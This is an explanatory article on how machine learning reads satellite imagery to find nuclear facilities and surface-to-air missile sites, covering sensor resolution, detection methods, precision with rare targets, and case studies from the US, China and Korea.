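# Machine learning on satellite imagery for finding nuclear sites and large data centers

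## What satellites record and how software reads the images

Machine learning on satellite imagery means training software on example pictures to find or compare things on the ground. Analysts have read satellite images by eye since the early 1960s, when the United States began to photograph Soviet and Chinese nuclear plants with its secret CORONA satellites. Public imagery started with the American Landsat program in 1972, and pictures with one-meter detail went on sale around 2000. In 2001 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set up an imagery unit to support safeguards, its checks that states do not divert declared nuclear material or hide undeclared nuclear activity. Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, traced this history and described tools for spotting new roads and buildings automatically as still under development.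 Software has since taken over some of the image analysis, at nuclear sites and more recently at the large data centers where companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI).

### Resolution, revisit time and area

Spatial resolution is the ground distance that one pixel covers. *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification* (Zhang, 2000) gives the usual rule of thumb that recognizing an object takes three to five pixels and describing it takes up to ten. Objects of roughly 100 m and up can therefore be recognized with 30 m pixels, and objects of about a meter and up with 30 cm pixels. The table applies this rule to a building site with one hall 200 m long and 100 m wide.

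| Imagery | Pixel size | Pixels on the hall | What the building site shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat (US government) | 30 m | about 22 | Cleared ground; the hall as a small pale patch |
| Sentinel-2 (European Space Agency) | 10 m | 200 | Cleared ground, wide new roads, the outline of large roofs |
| Planet (commercial) | about 3 m | about 2,200 | Separate buildings and the order in which they go up; trucks as specks at best |
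| Sharpest commercial images | about 30 cm | about 222,000 | Single vehicles, roof vents, single cooling fans |

The last row is based partly on advertising by DigitalGlobe, which launched WorldView-3, a satellite with 31 cm resolution, in 2014. The company claimed that the satellite's images show building vents, manhole covers and fire hydrants. Pabian found this plausible enough to expect that analysts could identify ventilation and cooling equipment at nuclear plants.

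Satellites with sharper cameras cover less ground. Halving the pixel size quadruples the number of pixels in a square kilometer, and the camera's detector and the radio link to the ground can handle only a limited number. A Landsat frame, 185 km on a side, holds about 38 million pixels in each 30 m band; at 30 cm the same ground would take 380 billion. Satellites with very sharp cameras therefore photograph narrow strips, mostly of places that somebody has ordered. Their revisit time, the interval between two images of the same place, can still be short because they tilt sideways to reach a target. It is one to five days for the one-meter satellites that Zhang described, but they cannot cover a whole country in that time. Planet got around this limit by using many small satellites. By 2015 it had put 101 of them, each the size of a shoebox, into orbit, toward a fleet meant to image the entire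 Earth every day at 3 m.

Cost is also a reason to search large areas with coarse images first. In 2015, Pabian put the price of a newly ordered 25 km² DigitalGlobe image at around $500. At that rate, covering the area of one Landsat frame on a single date would have cost about $680,000, while Landsat and Sentinel-2 images are free. Analysts therefore use "tipping and cueing", which Krawec (2025) illustrates with Sentinel-2 in *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age*. The free, coarse image shows that large-scale construction has begun somewhere (the tip), and the analyst then searches the archives for a sharp image of that place or orders a new one (the cue). Most automated searches follow the same plan, with software doing the first step and a person doing the second.

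### Optical, radar and thermal sensors

Optical sensors record reflected sunlight in visible and near-infrared bands. A panchromatic sensor records one broad band and produces a sharp black-and-white image, while a multispectral sensor records several narrower bands at coarser resolution. Software can merge the two into sharp color images like those on Google Earth. Optical sensors can't image the ground through cloud or in darkness, and a building looks different in snow, under a low sun, or from an angle that exposes its walls. Shadows can reveal objects too thin to appear in an image themselves. In a CORONA image of China's Jiuquan reactor from December 1969, Zhang could make out a perimeter fence and a tall stack only by their shadows. Analysts can also calculate an object's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun.

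Synthetic aperture radar sends radio pulses toward the ground and records the echoes, and it works at night and through cloud. A computer combines echoes from successive points along the orbit as if one very long antenna had received them all. By 2015, this could show detail down to about 25 cm. Metal edges and corners return strong echoes, so vehicles and fence lines stand out, sometimes even fences that vegetation would hide from an optical camera. The images are grainy, and tall objects appear to lean toward the sensor, which makes the images harder for a person to read than a photograph.

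Thermal sensors record the heat that surfaces give off, typically at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometers. These wavelengths are about 20 times longer than those of visible light, so a thermal camera would need an opening about 20 times wider to match the sharpness of an optical one from the same height. Thermal pixels are therefore large, 100 m on Landsat 8. The Korean satellite KOMPSAT-3A, in orbit since 2015, has 5.5 m pixels at shorter infrared wavelengths. The atmosphere makes exact temperatures hard to recover, but an analyst usually needs to know only whether a roof or a stretch of water is a few degrees warmer than its surroundings.

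### Four ways of reading an image

The software is mostly a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. In training, a program runs the network on images that people have labeled with the right answer, measures how far the output is from the label, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the network can score images that no one has labeled. The user then picks a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm.

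Image classification is the simplest use. The model takes a small square of imagery, called a tile, and outputs one label or score for the whole tile, such as "missile site, 0.93". Training examples take little work to prepare because each tile needs only one label. But the label does not indicate which part of the tile matters, so the model can learn to rely on the wrong part. If every missile site in the training examples lies among bare hills, the model may give a high score to bare hills alone.

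Object detection also locates objects within an image. The software draws a box around each detected object and gives it a category and a confidence score, so it can count objects too. People have to draw a box around every relevant object in the training images, which is slow. Detectors tend to miss objects only a few pixels wide or to draw one box around two neighboring objects. They also mistake look-alikes for the target, such as a round storage tank for a round cooling unit.

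Segmentation labels every pixel, for example as building or not building. The output is a map of the same area as the input image, which a user can use to compute how much of a site its buildings cover. To create training data, people trace the outline of each building, which is the most laborious kind of labeling. Errors typically occur at the edges of buildings, where the software merges adjacent roofs or includes a shadow or paved yard in a building. With 10 m pixels, an error of one pixel on every side adds a large fraction to the area of a small roof.

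Change detection compares two or more images of one place from different dates and marks what differs. A model can be trained on pairs of images in which people have marked the real changes. Software can also detect changes without labels by measuring how far each pixel's value is from its expected value and applying a threshold. Most differences between two satellite images are irrelevant. Crops ripen, snow melts, shadows move, and a slightly different camera angle shifts the tops of tall buildings. A change detector trained on too few examples of these differences flags them all.

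### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose that a classifier goes through 1,000 tiles, of which 50 contain a site.

| | Tiles with a site | Tiles without a site |
|---|---|---|
| Software raises an alarm | 40 | 20 |
| Software raises no alarm | 10 | 930 |

Suppose software scans 1,000 tiles, 50 of which hold a real site, and flags 60 tiles, 40 of them correctly. Recall is the share of real sites that the software finds, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real sites, here 40 of 60, or 67%. The false-positive rate is the share of empty tiles that the software flags, here 20 of 950, or about 2%. Lowering the threshold for an alarm raises recall but usually reduces precision. In a real search, far fewer than one tile in twenty holds a site, so at the same 2% rate, false alarms would far outnumber real finds.

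### Models trained in advance

Labeled pictures of nuclear plants are scarce because there are few nuclear plants. Much recent work therefore starts with a pretrained model, a network already trained on a very large number of satellite images, most of them unlabeled. A common training method is to hide part of an image and have the network reconstruct it. Users can then train this general-purpose model further ("fine-tune" it) on a smaller set of labeled examples.

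*Earth AI* (Bell, Aides and colleagues, 2025) reports how Google's pretrained network performed on public benchmarks after fine-tuning. The network classified 81.7% of images correctly on a test of building and land-use types, compared with 79.3% for the best earlier model. On a segmentation test, it scored 65.7%, compared with 63.1% for the best earlier model. A score of 100% would mean that the predicted and true areas match exactly. Google made these measurements itself.

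A second approach uses the pretrained model's output without retraining the model. This output is an embedding, a short list of numbers that summarizes a patch of imagery so that similar places receive similar numbers. AlphaEarth Foundations, a model from Google DeepMind, condenses a year of observations into 64 numbers for each 10 m pixel. Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEarth Foundations*, trained it on more than three billion observations from optical, radar and laser instruments, climate records and other sources. The model learns to reproduce what the various instruments measured at a spot during the year from its 64 numbers, so they keep what the measurements have in common and drop temporary effects such as a passing cloud. The published set covers the world's land for 2017 to 2024 and, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEarth Foundations helps map our planet in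 unprecedented detail* (2025), contains over 1.4 trillion embeddings a year.

With embeddings in hand, searching for similar places becomes arithmetic. Each AlphaEarth embedding is a list of 64 numbers scaled to length one, so the similarity of two places a and b is the sum

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₆₄b₆₄,

which equals 1 when the two are identical and falls as they diverge. A user takes the embedding of a known site, or the average of several, computes this sum against every stored embedding in a region, ranks the results and looks at the images of the highest-scoring places. No training is necessary.

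A reactor site covers thousands of 10 m pixels, and a pixel in the middle of its roof may resemble one in the middle of any other large roof. *Earth Embeddings as Products* (Fang, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) compared the seven ready-made embedding sets available in December 2025 and judged that those with one embedding per patch suit searching best, while those with one per pixel suit mapping. Earth Index, one of the patch sets, uses 384 numbers to describe each 320 m square, an area closer to the size of a facility. The paper also lists AlphaEarth's code and trained model as closed, so outsiders depend on the yearly releases. This limits its use for monitoring construction, because work that begins in March won't show up until that year's summary is released.

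AlphaEarth's embeddings have a smaller advantage over other methods when there are few training examples. Brown and colleagues ran 15 tests on subjects such as crop types, tree species and land cover. With the largest training sets, up to 300 examples per category, AlphaEarth's error was on average 23.9% lower than that of the next-best method. The advantage shrank to 10.4% with ten examples per category and to about 4% with one. Someone with only a handful of known enrichment plants to train on is in the range where the advantage was smallest.

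The results for detecting change were more modest still. Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the embeddings to distinguish places in the United States where land cover or land use had changed from places where it had not. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of changed and unchanged places classified correctly, was 78.4% for land cover and 79.3% for land use, compared with about 72% for the best alternatives and 50% for random guessing. Without labels, the figures dropped to about 71%, and a network pretrained on ordinary photographs did slightly better on land use.

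A detector pretrained on images and text together doesn't even need an example image. A user types "storage tank" and the software draws boxes around whatever fits the description. Bell and colleagues tested this on two public collections of aerial and satellite images, DOTA and DIOR. They measured mean average precision, which averages precision over all levels of recall and then over all categories of object. From text alone, their detector scored 31.8% on DOTA and 29.4% on DIOR, about double the 13.8% and 15.0% of the general-purpose model it was derived from. Thirty labeled examples per category raised the scores to 54.0% and 53.2%. Google's pretrained network, fine-tuned on the DIOR training set, scored 85.5% under a rule that counts a box as correct once it overlaps the true one by half. The other scores may rest on a stricter rule, so the comparison is rough. Even so, detection is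 much less accurate with a text description than with a few dozen examples, and a full training set improves it much further. Both collections cover everyday objects, such as ships, aircraft and tennis courts, and neither includes reactors or data centers.

*Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 120 public datasets that pair satellite or aerial images with text, many of them for training chatbot-like models that answer questions about an image. More such datasets appeared in 2025 than in all earlier years combined.

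### What nuclear facilities look like from above

All of this software depends on a site looking distinctive from above, and the steps of the nuclear fuel cycle differ greatly in how distinctive they look. The cycle begins at a uranium mine and a mill, which extracts uranium concentrate from the ore. Satellite images show pits or shaft heads, heaps of waste rock, a processing building with tanks, and ponds for the residue. A copper mine has much the same parts. Pabian suggested that hyperspectral sensors, which split light into up to hundreds of narrow bands, could tell uranium ore from copper or iron ore, but the satellites he listed had pixels of 17 to 34 m. Sundaresan, Srinivasan and Jasani (2015) point out in *Monitoring Uranium Mining and Milling using Commercial Observation Satellites* that states with an Additional Protocol, an extension of their safeguards agreement, must report the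 location of their uranium mines to the IAEA, including closed ones.

A chemical plant then converts the concentrate into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and an enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Plants that used the older enrichment method, gaseous diffusion, were large and hot. The three process buildings at Portsmouth, Ohio, were 440 to 680 m long and drew about 2,260 megawatts at full capacity, and their hot roofs were visible even in Landsat's 120 m thermal pixels. Centrifuges, which have replaced diffusion, need far less space and power. Zhang noted that centrifuge plants don't need cooling towers, and he estimated that a thermal sensor would need 20 m pixels and a sensitivity of a tenth of a degree to detect their roofs.

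Later results were slightly better. In a Landsat thermal image from September 2014, the centrifuge plant at Yongbyon in North Korea was warmer than its surroundings, with a hot spot at one corner. Pabian reports that sharper optical images then showed small cooling units at that spot. But the American scientist Siegfried Hecker had visited the plant in 2010, so analysts already knew what it was. Without that knowledge, an analyst would have seen a warm factory hall with some cooling equipment outside. Of all the steps, centrifuge enrichment most resembles ordinary industry, and it is one of the two routes to material for a bomb.

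The other route uses a reactor, which turns part of its uranium into plutonium. Reactors are easier to recognize. Krawec's guide uses China's CFR-600, a reactor that produces more plutonium than it consumes, as its example and lists what to look for: a windowless containment building 40 to 50 m long, usually domed, near the center of the site, with a ventilation stack beside it, a security perimeter and few entrances. Older reactors built for weapons plutonium often had large cooling towers, as many coal-fired power stations do. Zhang tells them apart by checking for coal, oil or gas stores and high-voltage lines leading away, which a production reactor lacks. A reactor can also use a cooling pond instead of towers, but it needs two to eight square kilometers of water to get rid of 1,000 megawatts of heat.

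Reprocessing plants dissolve spent reactor fuel to recover the plutonium. In CORONA images of the plant at Seversk in Siberia, Zhang found a building more than 800 m long, a "canyon" typical of large plants. Few other industries put up a building of that shape. Beside it stood a very tall stack that disperses any leaked radioactive gas, and holding ponds and railroad tracks surrounded it. A very small plant would be much harder to spot, and reprocessing gives off too little heat for commercial thermal sensors to detect.

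Human analysts have mistaken ordinary construction for nuclear sites. Pabian describes a suspected centrifuge plant in Syria that turned out to be a cotton mill, and a large cylindrical concrete foundation in Iran that looked like the start of a reactor but was for a hotel.

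## Searching southeastern China for missile batteries

Surface-to-air missile sites have a distinctive layout. Usually four to six launch pads, linked by a road and shielded by earth banks, form a ring around a command post. In 2017 Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri published one of the earliest wide-area searches with deep neural networks, meaning networks with many layers. *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* describes how they searched about 90,000 km² along the coast opposite Taiwan, once with people alone and once with people reviewing the software's alarms.

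Missile batteries are not nuclear sites, but the study by Marcum and colleagues is still the reference test for this kind of search. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues point out in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (2020) that most researchers test detectors on prepared collections of images, where targets are common. Marcum and colleagues instead scanned a whole region in which targets were extremely rare. They also timed people searching the same area without software and published the counts at each step, so readers can work out how much labor each find took.

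### From 94 examples to 2,079 candidates

The examples came from a public list of missile sites on a blog, IMINT and Analysis. The group checked the entries against sharp satellite images and kept 2,209 sites worldwide, all less than about 250 m across, small enough to fit in the networks' input images. Of the 108 sites in China, the group held back the 14 in the search area and trained the networks on the other 94. For examples of ordinary ground, it took images 5 km north, south, east and west of each site.

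Because 94 pictures are very few for training a deep network, the group started from networks already trained on 1.2 million ordinary photographs and used a program to make altered copies of its own pictures. The program mirrored each picture, rotated it in five-degree steps, shifted it by up to 40 pixels in eight directions and made black-and-white copies. This produced 9,504 versions of every picture, or about 893,000 images of missile sites. The copies help the network recognize a site regardless of its orientation or exact position, but they add no new layouts.

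The group compared four neural networks, which had between 5 and 100 layers for picking out visual features. They trained each network on four fifths of the examples, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had served as the test. Balanced accuracy rose from 94.9% for the shallowest network to 98.2% for the deepest, ResNet-101. ResNet-101 reached only 96.4% when trained and tested on the worldwide collection. The group took this as strong evidence for training on one country's sites, but the evidence is weaker than that because each version was tested on the kind of site it had trained on, and the worldwide sites vary more.

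For the search, the group downloaded about 66,000 image tiles with 1 m pixels, each 1,280 m on a side. It left out some 5,100 km² of mostly rural land where only coarser images were available, which reduced the area to 88,643 km². A window of 256 by 256 pixels moved across each tile in steps of 64 pixels, so each tile yielded 289 overlapping windows. ResNet-101 scored all 19.7 million windows, and the group counted the 9,278 that scored at least 99% as alarms.

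Because the windows overlap, one missile site normally sets off several alarms, which a second program merged. It added up the alarms within 150 m of each other, giving less weight to more distant ones, and then moved every alarm step by step toward the densest spot nearby. It combined alarms that ended up in the same place into one candidate and ranked the candidates by their combined score. It discarded alarms that had no neighbors. This left 2,079 candidates for people to review, covering about 0.15% of the searched area.

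### People with and without the software

Three students searched the whole region by eye. They had 500 to 900 hours of experience with satellite images but none with missile sites, and they received a one-hour briefing and about 15 sample pictures. Six other people reviewed the software's candidates one at a time on a web page, pressing a key to accept or reject each. Four of the six had never analyzed satellite images.

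| | Three students, by eye | Four novices, with software | Two experienced reviewers, with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 59.9 hours | 42 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Sites found, of 16 | 15, 12, 14 | 15, 15, 11, 14 | 15, 15 |
| Average recall | 85.4% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
| Wrongly accepted sites, all reviewers together | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The novices thus matched the students in less than an hour. After correcting for the land that the software skipped, Marcum and colleagues put the speedup at 81 times. The result for the experienced pair deserves less weight because one of them was Davis, the second author, who had written the briefing and studied the list from which 14 of the 16 sites came.

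The 42 minutes are the time people spent on the search, although SpaceNews reported them as the computer's search time. The network took about 13 hours to score the windows on four graphics processors, after about 23 hours of preparing the examples and training. The 42 minutes also exclude the work of compiling and checking the list of known sites.

Two of the 16 sites were missing from the public list. All three students found both, and the network then flagged both without having trained on them. The pads at one of them form a half circle facing Taiwan, a layout that no other Chinese site in the collection had, so the network could recognize a site that differed somewhat from its training examples.

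All six reviewers missed the same site because they were never shown it. ResNet-101 had given it a score of 99.999%, but in only one window, so the merging program discarded it as an isolated alarm. The total of 16 counts only the sites that somebody recognized. The authors were extremely confident in that total because nine people had gone over the region or its candidates, but both the people and the network could have missed a site with an unfamiliar layout.

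### Why missile sites suited the method

The ring of pads is a strong visual pattern that repeats from site to site. Color hardly matters, since accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point when the group tested its worldwide networks on black-and-white images. The sites' large size also helped. *Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks*, a 2018 paper on faster detectors, describes the sliding-window approach as workable for a single object size of hundreds of meters. Finding objects a tenth as large would require shrinking the window and its steps tenfold, which would increase the number of windows a hundredfold.

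The group also had a far better supply of examples than exists for any type of nuclear plant. But those examples made the task look somewhat easier than it was, because the group had dropped 361 sites whose launch pads didn't fit into the window and had included only places with a recognizable pattern of launch areas.

Above all, a reviewer could settle each case at a glance, because the only question was whether a site was there. Launchers move around, so the group couldn't tell active from inactive sites in a single image and put both into the training set. A detection therefore doesn't show that a site is in use. For example, two positions protecting the northern Russian port of Severodvinsk would still look like missile sites from above, although Russia has withdrawn at least two dozen missile systems from them since 2024, according to The Barents Observer.

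### What rare targets do to precision

Of the 2,079 candidates, 15 were real missile sites, a precision of 0.7%. The network had scored 98.2% in testing, and the gap is almost entirely because missile sites are so rare.

Suppose that a region consists of 100,000 tiles and 50 of them contain a site. Software with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% finds 45 sites. It also flags 1% of the 99,950 empty tiles, which makes about 1,000 false alarms, so precision is 45 out of 1,045, or 4%. In general, if p is the share of tiles with a site, r the recall and f the false-positive rate,

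precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p)).

Better recall would barely improve precision, which would rise only to 5% even if the software found all 50 sites. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would leave about 100 false alarms and raise precision to 31%. If only five tiles held a site, the original software would have a precision of 0.4%.

A search for ancient settlements in Iraq shows the same effect where targets are common. In *Archaeological Sites Detection with a Human-AI Collaboration Workflow* (2023), a network found 17 of 20 suspected sites in 104 km² and marked around 20 other shapes. It raised about eight times as many false alarms per square kilometer as the missile search, but its precision was still nearly one half because the area had one site per 5 km², compared with one per 5,500 km² in southeastern China.

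False-positive rates low enough for such a search are difficult to measure in advance. At the 99% threshold, ResNet-101 had wrongly flagged 1.6% of the empty images in testing. At that rate, the search would have produced about 315,000 alarms instead of 9,278. The Chinese test set contained only 376 different empty images, so a single mistake changed the measured rate by more than a quarter of a percentage point, while the alarm rate in the actual search was under 0.05%. Only a trial on a large area of ordinary ground can measure a rate that low, and the result may not hold in neighboring areas. The group divided its region into ten squares, and the number of candidates per 1,000 km² ranged from 9 to 62 across them.

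### Analyst hours per find

Precision of 0.7% sounds like failure, yet the software saved nearly all of the labor. The more useful measure is how much of an analyst's time each real find takes. If reviewers recognize every real site on the list,

analyst time per find = time per alarm / precision.

The novices spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each candidate. Since 0.7% of the candidates were real sites, that would be just under three minutes per site found, but the novices took slightly over three because they rejected a few real sites. The students who searched by eye needed about 4.4 hours per site found.

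This result depends on reviewing each candidate in 1.2 seconds. If an analyst had to order a new image and spend an hour on each candidate, as with a suspected centrifuge hall, the same list would take 139 hours per find. In the example with 100,000 tiles, spending an hour on each alarm would take 23 hours per find at a false-positive rate of 1% and about three hours at 0.1%. The same arithmetic applies to a search for unannounced data centers.

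Other researchers have accounted for reviewers' effort when scoring detectors. *SIMPL* (2021), a paper on training detectors with artificial images, reports recall at a fixed number of false alarms per square kilometer, because people have to inspect every detection. *Mapping industrial poultry operations at scale with deep learning and aerial imagery*, a 2021 search for poultry barns, gives recall more weight than precision, because later checks can remove false alarms but can't recover missed barns. That is right up to a point, but reviewers tire. Cannaday and colleagues warn of "error fatigue", in which people faced with mostly wrong alarms lose faith in the software. They calculate that a detector with 99% accuracy would make 88,000 errors over 10,000 km² of half-meter imagery. Reviewers who work fast can also miss real sites, and one of the 2017 novices rejected four of the 15 on the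 list.

### Looking for the parts of a site

Cannaday and colleagues, from the same group, searched the same region again, aiming to cut false alarms. A newer network, NASNet, trained on 101 Chinese sites outside the region, reduced the list to 354 candidates, including all 16 sites. Further networks then scanned half-meter images of each candidate for the parts of a missile site: launch pads, missiles, launch vehicles and groups of launch vehicles. A small additional network used the number of parts found within 150 m of the candidate's center to accept or reject it.

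| Method | Real sites on the list | False alarms | Precision | Alarms per real site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, 2017 | 15 | 2,064 | 0.7% | 139 |
| NASNet alone, 2020 | 16 | 338 | 4.5% | 22 |
| NASNet and parts, best result with every site kept | 16 | 39 | 29% | 3.4 |
| NASNet and parts, best balance of precision and recall | 15 | 11 | 58% | 1.7 |

The last two rows are probably optimistic. The group tried more than 200 combinations of parts, measurements and decision methods, and these rows show the ones that did best on the same 16 sites. In a new region, nobody would know beforehand which combination to pick. But among the combinations that kept every site, even the fifth-best left only 50 false alarms, so the improvement doesn't depend on one lucky choice.

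This saves little labor for missile sites, because reviewing 2,079 candidates already took less than an hour. It would matter far more for targets that take an hour each to check. Using parts also eases the shortage of examples, because the 101 sites provided nearly 9,800 labeled parts, although people had to mark them all.

### Other regions and later systems

The Missouri group also searched 9,500 km² around Beijing for aircraft and other objects. Hurt, Ouadou and colleagues list this work alongside the missile searches in *Scaling Deep Learning Research with Kubernetes on the NRP Nautilus HyperCluster* (2024), and say computing power is the limit on using such methods at scale.

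A civilian search came closer to the real purpose, which is to find unlisted sites. *Satellite Monitoring of Terrestrial Plastic Waste* (2022) reports that software led to 374 confirmed waste sites in Indonesia, more than twice the number in known databases. The software found about three unknown sites for every known one it missed. However, waste dumps are much more common than missile batteries, so a detector with the same error rates would produce fewer false alarms for each real site it found.

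Work on missile systems has since shifted toward detecting the launchers themselves. The French company Preligens advertises a detector that marks Russian S-300 and S-400 launchers whether their tubes are up or down, and illustrates it with a 2023 image of the area around Engels Air Base. This is a seller's claim, and one successful image doesn't show how many launchers the detector would miss across a region or how many false alarms it would raise. *We tracked secret Russian missile launchers in Ukraine using public satellite data*, an article in The Conversation, describes locating S-300 launchers by signs of their operation in free satellite data. That method can reveal a battery in use, which the 2017 search could not do.

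The layout of the sites is also changing. TWZ's *China Building SAM Sites That Allow Missiles To Be Fired From Within* describes two sites near the disputed border with India, visible in images from September 2025, where missiles can be fired from inside bunkers. A network trained on images of open launch pads arranged in rings may well miss these sites.

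## Teaching networks to recognize nuclear facilities from few examples

The group that searched China for missile batteries could draw examples from 2,209 known sites worldwide. Nuclear facilities are far scarcer. *Satellite Imagery Analysis for Critical Infrastructure* (Elliott, 2022) reports that Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center for nuclear energy, started with 338 reactors in 2022 and ended up with 242 usable sites. Other steps of the fuel cycle offer very few examples. In *Explainability in Satellite Based Remote Sensing of Nuclear Facilities*, Avalos (2023) counted 12 plants that convert uranium concentrate, and images of half of them were unavailable.

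Avalos, at Texas A&M University, tried an ordinary neural network on fewer than 500 images, with only five different pictures for each type of facility. It was right about 40 to 50% of the time. If the trial included all seven types he planned to cover, guessing would have scored 14%, so the network had learned something. Avalos still considered the result hard to trust. He also looked for visible features that set each type apart. Enrichment plants had many storage containers and buildings of equal size close together, but so do many warehouses. He left open which features distinguish conversion plants.

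A network trained on so few examples tends to overfit, memorizing peculiarities of the training images and failing on new ones. Avalos and Tsvetkov point out in *Deep Learning Based Event Identification for Reliable Monitoring of Nuclear Facilities* that the parts of a reactor site are easy to list, but their arrangement, style and surroundings differ from site to site. An undeclared plant may differ even more, because its builders have a reason to disguise it.

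### An early score above 99%

Power reactors are fairly easy to recognize. In 2017 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, released the Functional Map of the World, a dataset of one million satellite images with pixels of about 0.5 m. Each image has a box around a site and a label from one of 62 categories, including nuclear power plants. *Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning* (Pritt and Chern, 2020) describes the system Lockheed Martin entered in the accompanying contest. The system was in second place among 50 competitors when the paper was written.

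The system combined four networks that other developers had trained on ordinary photographs. Pritt and Chern trained them further on 363,000 of the labeled images, with a 63rd category for boxes that contained none of the listed sites. Another network combined the four networks' scores with 27 numbers about each image, such as its date, the angle of the sun and its location. On 53,000 held-back images, the system chose the right category 83% of the time. It scored 99% on wind farms, higher still on nuclear power plants and only 24% on office buildings.

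The high score for nuclear plants shows that their domes, cooling towers and large halls distinguish them from golf courses, shipyards and the other categories. But the system didn't have to find the plants, because a box already marked each site. It also received latitude and longitude, and since nuclear plants are concentrated in certain countries, part of the score may come from the coordinates rather than the image. The dataset has no category for enrichment or reprocessing plants.

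### Idaho's classifier and its explanation maps

The Idaho group started with common, non-nuclear facilities. *Identifying Critical Infrastructure in Imagery Data Using Explainable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) describes how the group trained DenseNet-161, one of the four networks in the Lockheed Martin system, on aerial photographs of nine types of American infrastructure, with 479 to 2,292 images of each type. Accuracy ranged from 97% for airports to 78% for gas-fired power plants and water treatment plants. The paper reports an overall accuracy of 90%, which matches the average of the best results for each type, but accuracy on all the held-out images together peaked at 82% during training.

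For reactors, the group used images from three commercial satellites, with pixels between 0.41 and 1.8 m across. *A Review on the State of the Art of Machine Learning* (Elliott, Shields and Trevino, 2022) gave a preliminary average accuracy of 86% in June. By October, the network correctly identified 98% of the reactors and mistook the rest for substations or hydroelectric dams. If each of the 242 sites was used for testing once, the network made about five mistakes.

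The network could only classify an image as a reactor, dam, substation or gas-fired power plant. Elliott's results therefore leave out most of the structures that would cause false alarms in a search for reactors, such as coal-fired stations with large cooling towers, cement works and domed sports halls. Elliott called the results encouraging but said they still needed rigorous validation.

To check what the network was responding to, the group used LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME divides an image into regions of similar pixels, hides different combinations of them and records the network's score each time. It then fits a simple formula,

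score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. A large positive weight wᵢ means that region i pushed the score up. On the resulting map, blue regions counted in favor of the chosen label and red ones against it.

Such a map can show that a network is recognizing reactors by the river beside them. To check for this, the Idaho group ran LIME on 100 random images of each of its nine ordinary facility types. The maps help a reviewer decide whether to believe a particular alarm, but the weights show only where the evidence is in the image, not how the network interpreted it. The maps also explain scores only for images that somebody has chosen to examine, so they can't reveal how the network would treat a plant with none of the familiar parts.

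Elliott and colleagues proposed a larger search built around this classifier. When it recognizes a reactor, a program checks whether the site is new by measuring its distance to every known reactor. If it is new, further classifiers look for the enrichment and fuel fabrication plants that would supply it. This makes sense for a reactor program, since a reactor is useless without fuel and several linked finds are more convincing than one. But the search for suppliers starts only after the software has found an unknown reactor, so it would miss a state that enriches uranium for a bomb without building a reactor. It also relies on classifiers for enrichment and fuel plants, the types with the fewest examples, and as of June 2022 the group had not yet trained them.

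### Outlining buildings at known complexes

In *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation*, Han, Ha and colleagues (2025), a group in Seoul, trained a network to outline buildings and other artificial structures without deciding whether they were nuclear. This task is easier and suits sites already under observation. It also avoids much of the shortage of training examples, because a single nuclear complex contains many buildings and ordinary towns supply more. The group combined an open dataset with its own images of well-known nuclear complexes.

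The network was an attention U-Net, a common design for segmentation. Its first half shrinks the image step by step into a coarse summary, and its second half expands the summary back to full size. Direct links between the halves restore the fine detail that shrinking loses, and an attention mechanism gives more weight to regions likely to contain a structure.

Han and colleagues tested the network on images of nuclear facilities from other sources, scoring it both by pixel and by structure. A pixel score alone can be misleading, because a network can label most pixels correctly by outlining a few large halls while missing every small building. The network extracted most of the structures of interest and raised some false alarms. It could save an analyst hours of tracing at a complex such as Yongbyon, but it wouldn't help pick out a nuclear site among factories, because it outlines factories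 too.

The tailored images matter because nuclear sites mix building types that towns don't have. *Semantic Segmentation with Deep Learning for Safeguards Imagery*, which presents a change-detection system, notes that this variety makes it harder to apply building detectors developed for cities.

### Pretraining and embeddings

Pretraining has the best evidence of the remedies for scarce examples. Pritt and Chern found that networks pretrained on photographs were more accurate than one trained from scratch and took days rather than weeks to train, but they didn't report the size of the accuracy gain. Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues measured the gain in *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), using 18,756 free satellite images of infrastructure, each 600 m on a side with 10 m pixels. They separated training and test images by dividing the world into 200 by 200 km blocks, so that neighboring sites would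 rarely end up in different sets.

Their measure is the F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table gives the average over ten facility types for DINOv3, the best of the pretrained networks. "Frozen" marks the embedding approach, in which the group trained only a simple classifier on the unchanged network's output.

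| Method | F1 with all training images | F1 with 30% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 39.2% | 28.7% |
| DINOv3, frozen | 37.6% | 34.6% |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned | 57.9% | 52.5% |

Fine-tuning gained 19 percentage points with all the images and 24 with fewer. Some of the gain comes from the pretrained networks being larger, with roughly 8 to 27 times as many parameters as the small network. DINOv3 beat networks pretrained on satellite images, even though it had learned from 1.7 billion ordinary web pictures.

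With all the training images, embeddings from every frozen network, including AlphaEarth, scored below the small network trained from scratch. With 30% of the images, frozen DINOv3 was six points ahead, which suggests that embeddings become useful when labels are scarce. But 30% is still about 4,000 images, far more than anyone has for enrichment plants.

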